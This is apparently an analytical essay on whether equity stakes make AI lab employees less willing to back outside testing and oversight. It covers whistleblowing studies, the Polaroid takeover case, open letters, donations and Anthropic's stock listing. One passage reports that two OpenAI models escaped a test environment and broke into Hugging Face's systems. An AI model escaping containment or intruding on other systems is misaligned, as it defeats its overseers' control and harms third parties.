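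The statistical evidence for the pattern is weak. The paper uses one-sided tests, which halve the calculated probability of getting such a result by chance. On the usual two-sided test, that probability is about 7% for the interaction between vesting and option price, above the customary 5% limit. It drops just below 5% after adjusting for work experience and self-interest.

Scheetz and colleagues also compared the option holders with a control group of 216 salaried employees. The control group's ratings averaged 5.85 and the option holders' averaged 5.69, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scheetz and colleagues treat this as support for Sloan. But 57% of the control group said they had held stock options at some point, so most of the group was already familiar with them. All these ratings are also high, as expected when people imagine using an anonymous hotline with no consequences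 for themselves.

A later experiment, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), found that people in public companies were more willing to report when their restricted stock took longer to vest, while people in private companies were more willing when it vested sooner. The difference could reflect how hard it is to sell shares in a private company, but it also means that no simple rule about longer or shorter vesting is safe to apply to every lab.

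Restricted shares seem to affect speaking up differently from unrestricted ones, but the direction of the difference depends on the reward, the type of company and perhaps the current share price. The experiments give little support either to the idea that equity always silences people or to the idea that tying employees to the company's long-term value will make them speak up.

### Staff as allies of management in takeovers

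Hostile takeovers are a different kind of outside check. A bidder, or raider, tries to buy control of a company over its managers' objections, and the threat of this is supposed to discipline managers who run the company badly. Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, explain why employees often side with the managers.

In their model, the manager owns few shares and dislikes the trouble of supervising staff. Strict supervision would let the company get the same effort from staff for lower pay, but he would have to do the supervising while other shareholders collected most of the savings. So he supervises loosely and pays well. A raider with a controlling stake would keep much more of the savings and would therefore supervise strictly and cut pay, so staff prefer the current manager.

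Now suppose that staff own enough shares for the raider to need their consent. Let S be the total pay he would cut, w the fraction of the company that staff own, and t the fraction he bought quietly before announcing his bid. If the takeover succeeds, staff lose S in pay but gain wS because their shares rise, so they will sell only if he pays them an extra

(1 − w)S

Other shareholders won't sell for less than their shares will be worth after the takeover, so the raider profits only on the shares he already had. If he had a fraction t of the company and the takeover raises its value by S, he makes tS. The staff, who own a fraction w, would need an extra (1 − w)S. He and the staff can't own more than the whole company between them, so t is smaller than 1 − w and the bid loses money. If S is $10 million, w is 20% and t is 5%, the staff would need an extra $8 million and the raider would make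 only $500,000.

In the formula, staff lose less from the takeover as w rises, so their shares weaken their opposition. They resist because of their pay and working conditions, and the shares only give them the votes to do it. The worry about AI labs is nearly the reverse, that the shares themselves give staff the motive.

There is fairly good evidence that employee share plans deter takeovers. Pagano and Volpin cite an estimate by Rauh that each extra 1% of a company owned by employees lowers the chance of a takeover by up to 2 percentage points. They also report his finding that employee ownership fell when Delaware's courts approved the poison pill in the mid-1990s, which suggests that some managers had been using the plans as a takeover defence and no longer needed them. Other studies found that share prices tended to fall when companies set up such plans.

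Employees seem less willing to protect managers who give them little in return. ECGI's *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* covers 3,778 acquisitions by large American companies between 1996 and 2009. Where employees owned at least 5% of the buyer, its share price did worse when it announced a deal, and managers who overspent on acquisitions were less likely to face a takeover bid in the next three years. But the poor returns were concentrated at companies that treated their staff well, paid unusually high wages or had more unionised workers.

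#### Polaroid, 1988–1989

The best-known case is Polaroid, the instant camera company. In June 1988, Shamrock Holdings, an investment company controlled by Roy Disney's family, told Polaroid's chief executive that it owned almost 5% of the shares and asked for a meeting. They scheduled it for 13 July. On 12 July, Polaroid's board set up an employee share plan with 14% of the company's stock, and the meeting never took place.

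The size of the plan mattered because, under Delaware law, a hostile bidder who got less than 85% of the shares could have to wait three years to complete a merger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shamrock’s Losing Bid for Polaroid Ends Up Profitable*. If employees kept their 14%, only a few other shareholders had to refuse to sell to keep the bidder below 85%. Shamrock told the court that Polaroid's documents showed it had rushed to act before a "raider surfaces", and Polaroid replied that it had been working on the plan before Shamrock appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid’s Rush on ESOP Illegal, Shamrock Claims*.

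In *Shamrock Holdings, Inc. v. Polaroid Corp* (1989), the Delaware Court of Chancery restated its view that the plan was partly defensive but "fundamentally fair". The judge thought employees would probably care more about their jobs than about the premium a bidder offered for their shares. By then Shamrock had raised its bid from $42 to $45 a share, but more than two-thirds of Polaroid's employees had signed a petition against it, and their representatives had lobbied Congress. Polaroid had also sold $300 million of preferred stock to a friendly investor and begun buying back its own shares. Shamrock gave up soon afterwards.

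The petition is weak evidence about the effect of owning shares. The plan had bought its stock with borrowed money to be repaid over many years, so most employees could have had little stock of their own when they signed. They were mainly defending their jobs. According to NCEO's *Polaroid Case Casts Doubt on Mirror Voting/Tendering*, a federal judge later drew a similar distinction when he ruled that the plan's trustee must judge what was best for members as plan participants, not as employees.

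### How far the findings apply to AI labs

None of these studies examines employees deciding whether to ask for an outside check that the law doesn't require. Accounting fraud is illegal and harms investors who paid too much for their shares, whereas a lab that declines an outside test has usually broken no law, and nobody can say in advance whether its model will hurt anyone.

This difference could make equity matter more at an AI lab. Call and colleagues list personal integrity, a wish not to be complicit and a wish to stop the harm among the reasons people report fraud. All three are weaker when the company is making a lawful choice that sensible colleagues defend, so a financial reason to stay quiet can more easily outweigh them. The SEC also offers no reward for revealing that a lab skipped a voluntary test. In Rose and colleagues' experiment, restricted stock could discourage reporting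 only when no large reward was available.

Public scrutiny may also do less to encourage reporting at AI labs. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) ran an experiment in which a manager's law-breaking benefited the company but harmed society. Financial rewards always increased reporting, but public scrutiny could increase or reduce it, depending on how visible the harm was to the public. At an AI lab, the harm from an untested model may be invisible to everyone until something goes wrong.

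But an employee who wants an outside test has much less reason to worry about her shares than one who reports a fraud. Exposing a fraud is likely to lower the share price as soon as people find out, because the fraud had inflated it. An outside test can leave a shareholder better off, as in the earlier payoff calculation. She can also suggest one in an ordinary meeting without accusing anybody of a crime.

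The size of any effect at AI labs can't be estimated from these studies because the amounts of money differ so much. In the imaginary company with 5,000 employees, the difference between companies where employees stayed quiet and the others came to a few thousand dollars of stock per person. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in a single year. If small grants do buy silence, grants as large as OpenAI's could buy much more of it. But if the small grants only reflected optimism or a shortage of cash, the comparison provides no evidence about AI labs.

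Holderness and colleagues' results probably transfer best to AI labs, because the behaviour they studied is often legal and happens in everyday decisions. A lab's staff could similarly give testers less time, limit the questions they may ask, or schedule a launch before the results are due. Each choice would have a business reason, and no one would have to lie. The link was weaker at companies with independent boards, which is encouraging, although the study can't prove that the boards caused the difference.

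The takeover research applies better to the November 2023 letter at OpenAI than to external testing, since outside testers don't take control of a lab or cut anyone's pay. Employees at a lab that pays well may still trust their managers' judgement over an outsider's, but the Polaroid case gives no reason to think their shares would be the cause.

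## Employees who backed oversight while holding shares

Since 2024, more than a thousand people working at AI labs have signed statements supporting some kind of outside oversight, and most of them presumably held equity at the time. This suggests that owning shares does not by itself turn staff against scrutiny. But the statements differ a great deal in what the signers wanted and what they risked, and the one with the most signatures was one of the safest to sign.

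### Two letters in 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements, or threats to vested equity, against people who criticise them over risk. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and the freedom to raise them in public if they protected trade secrets. If other routes had failed, they wanted labs not to punish anyone who published confidential information about a risk. They did not ask for external testing, though an outside organisation that hears such concerns could end up scrutinising a lab.

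Seven people signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name. Six had already left the lab they had worked for, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Any former OpenAI employees who still held units were taking a financial risk, because the company had not yet agreed to let them sell on the same terms as current employees. Nanda risked his job but probably less of his savings, since Google DeepMind pays its staff in Alphabet stock, which is publicly traded.

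Three months later, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter backing SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). This letter comes closest to a direct test of whether staff with equity oppose scrutiny. The version of the bill sent to the governor would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

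Even so, the auditors would have checked whether a company was obeying the law, rather than testing its models. On testing, the signers said only that it was "feasible and appropriate" for the companies to do it. The bill also protected whistleblowers, so some signers may have cared about that and little about audits. The bill's demands were also fairly modest. In a separate letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and noted that it required no licence and no government permission before training a model.

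Axios names three of the 120 signatories: Hinton, who had left Google; Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI; and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. It does not say how many of the 120 still worked at a lab. OpenAI opposed the bill, so any of its current employees who signed were contradicting their employer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group instead, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

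### Former staff against OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. All gave their names, and most had worked on AI safety or policy. They accused OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission that had attracted them to it. At the time, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business, so the former employees were defending a form of independent scrutiny, though again not external testing.

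Todor Markov, a researcher and one of the former employees in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), said he would lose a lot of money if Musk won: "A large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity." He was backing a check on the company against his own financial interest.

How much he was risking is less clear. Suppose he had $1 million of OpenAI equity, a win for Musk would have cut its value by 30%, and the brief raised the chance of that win by one percentage point. His expected loss would have been $3,000. He also worked at Anthropic by then, and any equity he held there might have risen in value if OpenAI was weakened. He backed the brief despite his OpenAI stake, but on these invented numbers the stake gave him only a weak reason not to.

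Less than two weeks later, more than 30 people published *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. Goldman (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that nine of them were former OpenAI employees. Any who still had units were opposing a change that could have made them richer. The letter cites reports that recent investors had insisted on removing the cap on profits.

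The *Right to Warn* letter, the court brief and the letter to the attorneys general carry 28 named signatures from lab staff, but these come from only 19 people. Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo signed all three. Rosie Campbell, who signed the court brief, had also signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, so people who signed that letter did not necessarily oppose oversight.

### A statement, a resignation and a leak in 2026

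In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About a week later, staff at several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any lab to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

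By the evening of 28 July the list had 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it. A shareholder had little to fear from signing, because any slowdown would apply to every lab at once and her company would not lose ground to its rivals.

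Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was one of the signers. He resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns*, 2026). He left two months before any of his equity would have vested (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). The shares would have vested at about the time Anthropic listed.

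Coxon's case shows that a large pending grant doesn't keep every employee from leaving. It is weaker evidence about how shareholders behave, because he had no Anthropic shares when he spoke out. He gave that as a reason to believe him, telling Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, and that he kept his job. Hubinger presumably has equity. But Amodei had also been calling for a slower pace, so agreeing with Coxon was less risky at Anthropic than it would have been at a company whose leaders denied the danger.

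On 24 November, days after Anthropic's listing, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Withholding the best models or halting training would probably hurt the share price badly, so owning shares had not persuaded these employees that the models were safe.

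Mills had more than two dozen sources, all anonymous and some from outside the companies, and "many employees" could mean fifty or several thousand. The sources were also not demanding outside tests. One option under discussion was to keep the most powerful models inside the labs, which could leave outsiders with less to examine. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had raised this problem in a July comment on "Pacing the Frontier", warning that rules covering only public models might push the most advanced capabilities "beyond independent scrutiny".

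### Political donations

American law requires campaigns to report larger donors' names and employers, so donating is public as well as costly. The table separates executives from other staff. Most of its figures come from Mission Local, which reviewed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Public First, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance are political committees that favoured candidates who support AI safety rules. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener are state legislators who wrote AI safety bills and ran for Congress.

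| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Executives** | | |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and his wife | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Public First | $1 million |
| **Other staff** | | |
| 5 at Anthropic | Public First | $2.2 million |
| 1 at Anthropic | Dream NYC | $790,000 |
| 45 at Anthropic | Alex Bores | $254,000 |
| 34 at Anthropic | Scott Wiener | about $200,000 |
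| 2 at OpenAI | Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 |
| 1 at OpenAI | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| 16 at OpenAI | Alex Bores | $86,000 |
| 17 at OpenAI | Scott Wiener | $93,000 |
| 1 at Google DeepMind | Public First | $250,000 |

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, who narrowly lost. The group says it supports federal AI rules and opposes only those that would stifle innovation (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). The Brockmans have promised the group and its allies another $25 million.

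Mission Local found no OpenAI employee who matched Brockman's giving, but that doesn't mean most staff disagreed with him. An engineer who was happy with light regulation had little reason to donate when the company's president had already given millions.

The donations from OpenAI employees are better evidence of independence than those from Anthropic employees, because OpenAI's donors were working against their own president. Anthropic's staff gave to the same causes as their chief executive, and the company itself backs Public First. A shareholder there could also hope that new rules would burden less careful rivals more. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI who gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC, said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

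OpenAI's staff also raised the matter at work, pressing the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, at a tense meeting in May 2026 to clarify the company's links with Leading the Future. Staff were pleased when OpenAI published a post on 1 June distancing itself from the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that such donors have skills that are hard to replace and "presumably have job security". If so, the bargaining power that let staff defeat OpenAI's board in 2023 also makes it safer for them to oppose their executives.

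Few Anthropic employees donated directly to campaigns. Together they gave more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. That works out to about 70 donors at a company that now has more than 5,000 employees. The top three donors gave nearly a third of the money.

### Why raw counts mislead

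In November 2023, 747 OpenAI employees signed the letter against the board. Far fewer people signed each of the 2024 and 2025 statements, and more signed "Pacing the Frontier". Neither comparison is strong evidence of how many employees support oversight.

| Statement | Signers from labs | Still employed at a lab | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | about 120 | some | at least some |
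| Court brief, April 2025 | 12 | none at OpenAI | 12 |
| Letter to attorneys general, April 2025 | 9 | none at OpenAI | 9 |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | 1,134 | nearly all | 867 |

The labs' workforces have grown a lot since 2023, when the 747 signers were 97% of OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Andrew Trask's calculation that the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn, which listed 10,473 employees at OpenAI. That figure may be too high, since the company paid stock to roughly 4,000 people in 2025. But even if OpenAI had only 4,000 employees, its 350 signers would be less than 9% of staff.

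The risks of signing also differed greatly. In November 2023, when almost everybody at OpenAI signed, refusing may have been riskier. The few who signed *Right to Warn* were more exposed, and all those still at OpenAI withheld their names. In July 2026, with both companies' approval, 76% of the signers were willing to be named. The other 24% stayed anonymous, which suggests that some feared consequences even then, although others may just have wanted to avoid attention online.

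Readers can't tell whether an anonymous signer of one letter also signed another document by name. For example, the two anonymous former employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter could be among the twelve who filed the brief ten months later.

How organisers collected signatures also matters. A group of long-serving employees drafted the 2023 letter during a crisis that everyone at the company was following. Two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Guidelight's co-founder Steven Adler had signed both the court brief and the letter to the attorneys general. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff. Many of the people who didn't sign may never have been asked, so it would be wrong to count them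 as opponents.

Each new signature in 2023 also strengthened the staff's threat to leave. A thousandth signature on a request to the US government adds much less, so an employee who fully agreed with the request might not have bothered to sign it.

### Equity, seniority, job or prior belief

Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at the highest rate and Google's at the lowest, the opposite of what we would expect if equity made people oppose oversight. Google's staff can sell their shares easily, and the value of those shares depends less on AI than the value of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff were a few months from a listing and had a great deal of money tied up in one company. But Anthropic also recruits more people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed. The comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but it doesn't show whether even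 more of Anthropic's staff would have signed if they had owned no shares.

These sources can show that equity doesn't always make people hostile to scrutiny. But none of them compares what signers and non-signers owned, or counts the people who privately wanted oversight and kept quiet to protect their shares.

Seniority explains some of the pattern. Well-known researchers and executives were much more likely than the average employee to sign "Pacing the Frontier", and senior staff were among Anthropic's biggest campaign donors. Senior people usually have the most equity, so if equity made people less willing to back oversight, they should have been the most reluctant. But they are harder to replace and may already have enough money not to worry about losing some of it. Seniority doesn't determine which side someone takes, though. Brockman and Amodei each co-founded a leading lab but gave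 to opposing political groups.

Job type better explains the acts that required a sacrifice. Most of the twelve former employees who filed the brief had worked in safety or policy, and Transformer found that many of the largest donors at OpenAI appear to work in areas related to safety. Safety researchers see the risks most closely, but outside oversight would also raise demand for their skills, so their motives aren't purely altruistic either. Some supporters worked in other areas. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, was one of the five who gave to Public First, and recruiters and sales staff signed "Pacing the Frontier".

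Employees' beliefs before they had much equity probably best explain their support for oversight. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to see AI as a major risk. Some employees also seem to have kept their views after getting shares in a different lab. Leike left OpenAI over its approach to safety and joined Anthropic, and has since supported SB 1047, given money to Public First and signed "Pacing the Frontier". Daniel Ziegler signed the *Right to Warn* letter as a former OpenAI employee, and two years later, as an Anthropic employee, he gave $790,000 to Dream NYC.

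Two people chosen because they kept speaking out can't show what happens to a typical employee. The typical employee may also be changing. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. People who join a listed company with 5,000 staff are less likely to share the convictions of its first fifty employees, so future shareholding staff may support oversight less than Anthropic's record up to 2026 suggests.

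## Share sales, stock listings and whether cashing out frees staff to speak

Between December 2024 and November 2026, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had the chance to sell roughly $40 billion of equity. This could have made them either more or less willing to criticise their employers.

An employee who has sold $5 million of stock can buy a house and live for years without a salary. If her employer fires her, she loses her unvested equity but can still support her family, so she may be more willing to speak. Her unsold shares could have the opposite effect. If they keep gaining value and she can sell more of them in a few months, bad publicity could cost her more than it would have before she sold anything.

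An employee can sell some of her stock and still end up with more at stake in the company than before. Suppose an OpenAI employee had $20 million of vested stock in October 2025 and sold $5 million of it. OpenAI's valuation rose by about 70% over the next ten months. If the share price had risen as much, her remaining $15 million would have grown to about $25.6 million. The real rise was probably smaller, because OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, but any rise above a third would make her remaining stock worth more than the original $20 million.

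### The main sales since 2024

OpenAI's sales grew quickly after the $86 billion deal that Altman's firing had interrupted.

| Sale | Company valuation | Buyer | Size and sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | SoftBank | Up to $1.6 billion; about 400 people eligible, with a $10 million cap each |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | About $500 billion | Outside investors | $6.6 billion; more than 600 sellers, about 75 of them at the $30 million cap |
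| Anthropic, April 2026 | $350 billion | Investors | Staff sold less than investors wanted to buy |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI itself | About $7 billion |
| Anthropic's listing, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion at the offer price | Public investors | Up to 315 million insider shares sellable on the first day, worth $26 billion at the offer price |

The 2024 sale was open to 400 people, some of whom had already left OpenAI. Goldman reports that the company had more than 2,000 employees at the time, so less than a fifth of staff were eligible. The 400 held about $2 billion of eligible stock, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If too many people wanted to sell, former employees could count on selling only $2 million each.

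The October 2025 sale was four times as big. About 75 sellers reached the cap and together received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, while the other sellers averaged about $8 million. Smalera (2026) argues in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* that OpenAI designed the sale for the few researchers whom rivals most wanted to hire. But long-serving employees own the most stock, so they would have received the most money in almost any sale, and a cap reduces their share. Smalera works for Augment, which sells services for trading private shares.

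His broader argument, that tender offers have become a way to retain staff, is more convincing. The company decides when employees can sell and helps set the price. An employee who expects another offer next year has a reason to stay for it and to avoid trouble in the meantime.

In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan to let Anthropic employees sell shares. Smalera reports that the offer closed in April with too few sellers because employees chose to keep their equity. They may have had enough cash already, or expected the price to rise. Either way, their decision is some evidence against the first prediction, since people who turn down money are probably not waiting for it before they speak.

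OpenAI bought its employees' shares itself in August 2026, so their chance to sell depended on the company's money rather than outside investors'. In earlier sales, OpenAI needed investors such as Thrive Capital or SoftBank to put up the cash. When the company pays, management can hold a sale without finding a buyer, but it can also decide that the money is better spent on something else. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and then reportedly considered delaying it. Staff therefore know that they may get a much larger chance to sell, but they don't know when.

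### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them to investors at $83 each. At that price, its employees' shares were worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026).

If the $232 billion total includes the seven co-founders, that average is far too high for the other employees. The co-founders' stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. Without them, the total would be $93 billion, or less than $18 million for each of the other employees.

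The reported total probably leaves out the founders' own shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites Anthropic's filings as showing that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, the options were worth about $144 billion after subtracting the purchase price, and the other awards about $91 billion. These add up to $235 billion, almost exactly the reported total, without any of the founders' ordinary shares.

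If that is where the $232 billion came from, it isn't quite a measure of wealth. It would include awards that employees have yet to earn and would lose by leaving, but exclude shares they already own, such as those from options they exercised years ago.

The average is misleading even when the founders are excluded. Cameron cites model-based estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. Fore puts the second group at 400 or more. On Hill.com's figures, the 600 richest held at least $60 billion, more than a quarter of the total, while the median employee held only slightly more than $10 million. She could still retire on that amount if her equity has vested and she can sell it.

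The options' low purchase price also affects how staff might view an outside test. In the earlier example, a 5% fall in the share price cost an option holder a quarter of her stake. An option to buy an $83 share at $2.91 would lose only 5.2% of its value from the same fall, so the average option at Anthropic behaves almost exactly like a share. Employees who joined shortly before the listing probably have options with much higher purchase prices, so a bad headline could cost them a larger proportion of their options' value.

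### A year of sale dates

In August 2026 Anthropic was planning to let some existing shareholders sell shares in the listing and was considering longer lock-ups than usual for the rest of their shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that the founders received nearly $2 billion from the listing. That is only about 1.4% of their combined stakes.

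Other employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day. They can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. In between, from 15 December to 2 February, four batches totalling about 1.3 billion shares become available for sale. MarketWatch notes that these include Class N shares, which belong mainly to Anthropic's business partners, so the batches are presumably meant more for investors than for staff.

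The largest release follows the 2026 results, with about 1.7 billion shares becoming sellable on the second full trading day after they come out. More follow roughly every two weeks after each later earnings report until none are left. An Anthropic employee will therefore nearly always have a sale date coming up for about a year after the listing. If the second prediction is right, she will be most careful about what she says during that period.

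In the payoff model, a shareholder also has most reason to dislike a test just before she can sell. With that model's numbers, she is better off without the test if she can sell more than a sixth of her stake after the result and before a disaster. An Anthropic employee who sold 10% on the first day can sell 35 of every 90 remaining shares, or 39%, after the 2026 financial results. A test result just before that sale would hurt her much more than the same result a month after it.

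Nobody outside the company can yet tell how many employees sold shares on the first day. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but MarketWatch points out that the volume doesn't show who sold.

#### What the price did next

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day just above $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On Tuesday 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). The low for that week was $73.85, but the shares rose 15.9% the following Monday (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). Within seventeen minutes of the market opening on 4 December, the price reached a record $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 (TMTPost, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

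For example, an employee with 100,000 vested shares had stock worth $8.3 million at the offer price. If she sold 10,000 shares at the first day's close, she received about $970,000 before tax. The other 90,000, which she could not yet sell, were worth $6.6 million at the next week's low and $11.2 million at the peak on 4 December. That rise, in less than two weeks, was more than four times the cash she had received. The sale made her more secure, but most of her money still depended on the price in 2027.

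Swings this large should also make the loss from a poor test result seem smaller. Before 10 a.m. the shares were at $114.44, 5.45% below the previous day's close, which is a slightly larger fall than the 5% assumed earlier for a test that finds a problem. An employee who can tolerate that fall can presumably tolerate a similar one after a test. But people often mind a loss more if a colleague caused it, so she may not forgive the colleague who asked for the test.

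The price that week also gives a rough idea of how much bad safety news affects the shares. On 24 November, the day the shares closed below $83, Mills published the report about employees who feared their own companies' unreleased models. The shares had already been falling, so the report may have had nothing to do with the drop. They closed 30% higher the following Monday, by which time any harm from the report was hard to see. AiSeek observes that the recovery coincided with debate about proposals to slow some AI development, so investors were buying despite that debate.

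One week of trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that staff who talk about danger will wipe out their colleagues' savings.

#### Insider trading and internal candour

A listing also creates a legal problem for employees who know about test results. If a tester finds that a forthcoming model is dangerous, and the finding could move the share price, staff who have heard about it can't lawfully sell shares until it is public. The company can respond by telling fewer people, which would protect staff from accusations of insider trading but leave fewer employees able to object if management ignored the result.

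In July 2026 Anthropic was considering a rule that all employees sell shares only through plans that fix the dates, amounts and prices in advance, according to 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. One aim was to keep information flowing freely inside the company, where Amodei gives staff a long talk twice a month and often writes bluntly on the internal messaging system. Another was to spread out employees' sales so that they didn't push down the share price.

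Such a rule would be very unusual. The law firm Gibson Dunn found that only 13% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, require or encourage even directors and executives to trade solely through these plans. Most listed companies let ordinary staff trade freely for a few weeks after each set of results.

Under a plan that fixes sale dates in advance, an employee who learned of a bad test result couldn't rush to sell before the news came out, or be accused of it. She would therefore have one less reason to keep the result quiet. But she would still want the news to come out after her scheduled sale, and she would know the date.

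### The interview question

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, cites Axios reporting that Amodei worried about retaining employees who are committed to the mission when the financial rewards are so large. Anthropic had also begun asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

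One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had told their interviewer they would not welcome their equity falling to zero. The candidate wanted to do good and build a lasting business. It would be worrying if this answer disqualified people, because employees who admit that money matters to them may be more honest than those who deny it.

Asking candidates whether they would accept their stock becoming worthless for the sake of safety is probably a poor filter. Candidates can guess which answer Anthropic wants, and some pay more than $4,000 for coaching before they apply. Someone with no shares yet gives up nothing by saying she wouldn't mind losing them, and her answer may change after three years, when she has $10 million of stock and a mortgage. The question may work better as a warning, since new employees can't later complain that they weren't told of the risk.

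Mowshowitz thinks the document Anthropic filed for investors before its listing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to do this. But the employees who passed the interview now own the same shares as investors who may never have considered such a sacrifice.

### Pledges and donated shares

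Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, their pledges would together be worth about $111 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion. In October 2026 the company also said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, according to ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). With 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the listing, that 5% would be worth about $56 billion at the offer price.

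Anthropic says a total of roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". The fund and the founders' pledges account for 12% to 15%, depending on whether the calculation includes shares that don't exist yet, such as those from unexercised options. Other employees' share donations and any company matching could make up some of the rest, but ABC News doesn't give a breakdown.

An employee who has promised to give her shares away may care about their price as much as one who plans to keep the money. If she plans to fund disease research, a 5% fall in the share price means 5% less money for it. She may also find it easier to oppose an outside test, because she can tell herself that she is protecting patients, whereas someone protecting her own savings might feel guilty. Company matching gives her even more reason to care about the price. If her employer adds one share for each share she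 donates, every dollar off the share price costs her chosen charity two dollars per share she gives.

A pledge also lets the donor keep voting her shares until she hands them over, and choose which charities receive them. The founders' majority vote comes from a separate share, so giving away most of their wealth need not reduce their power over the company.

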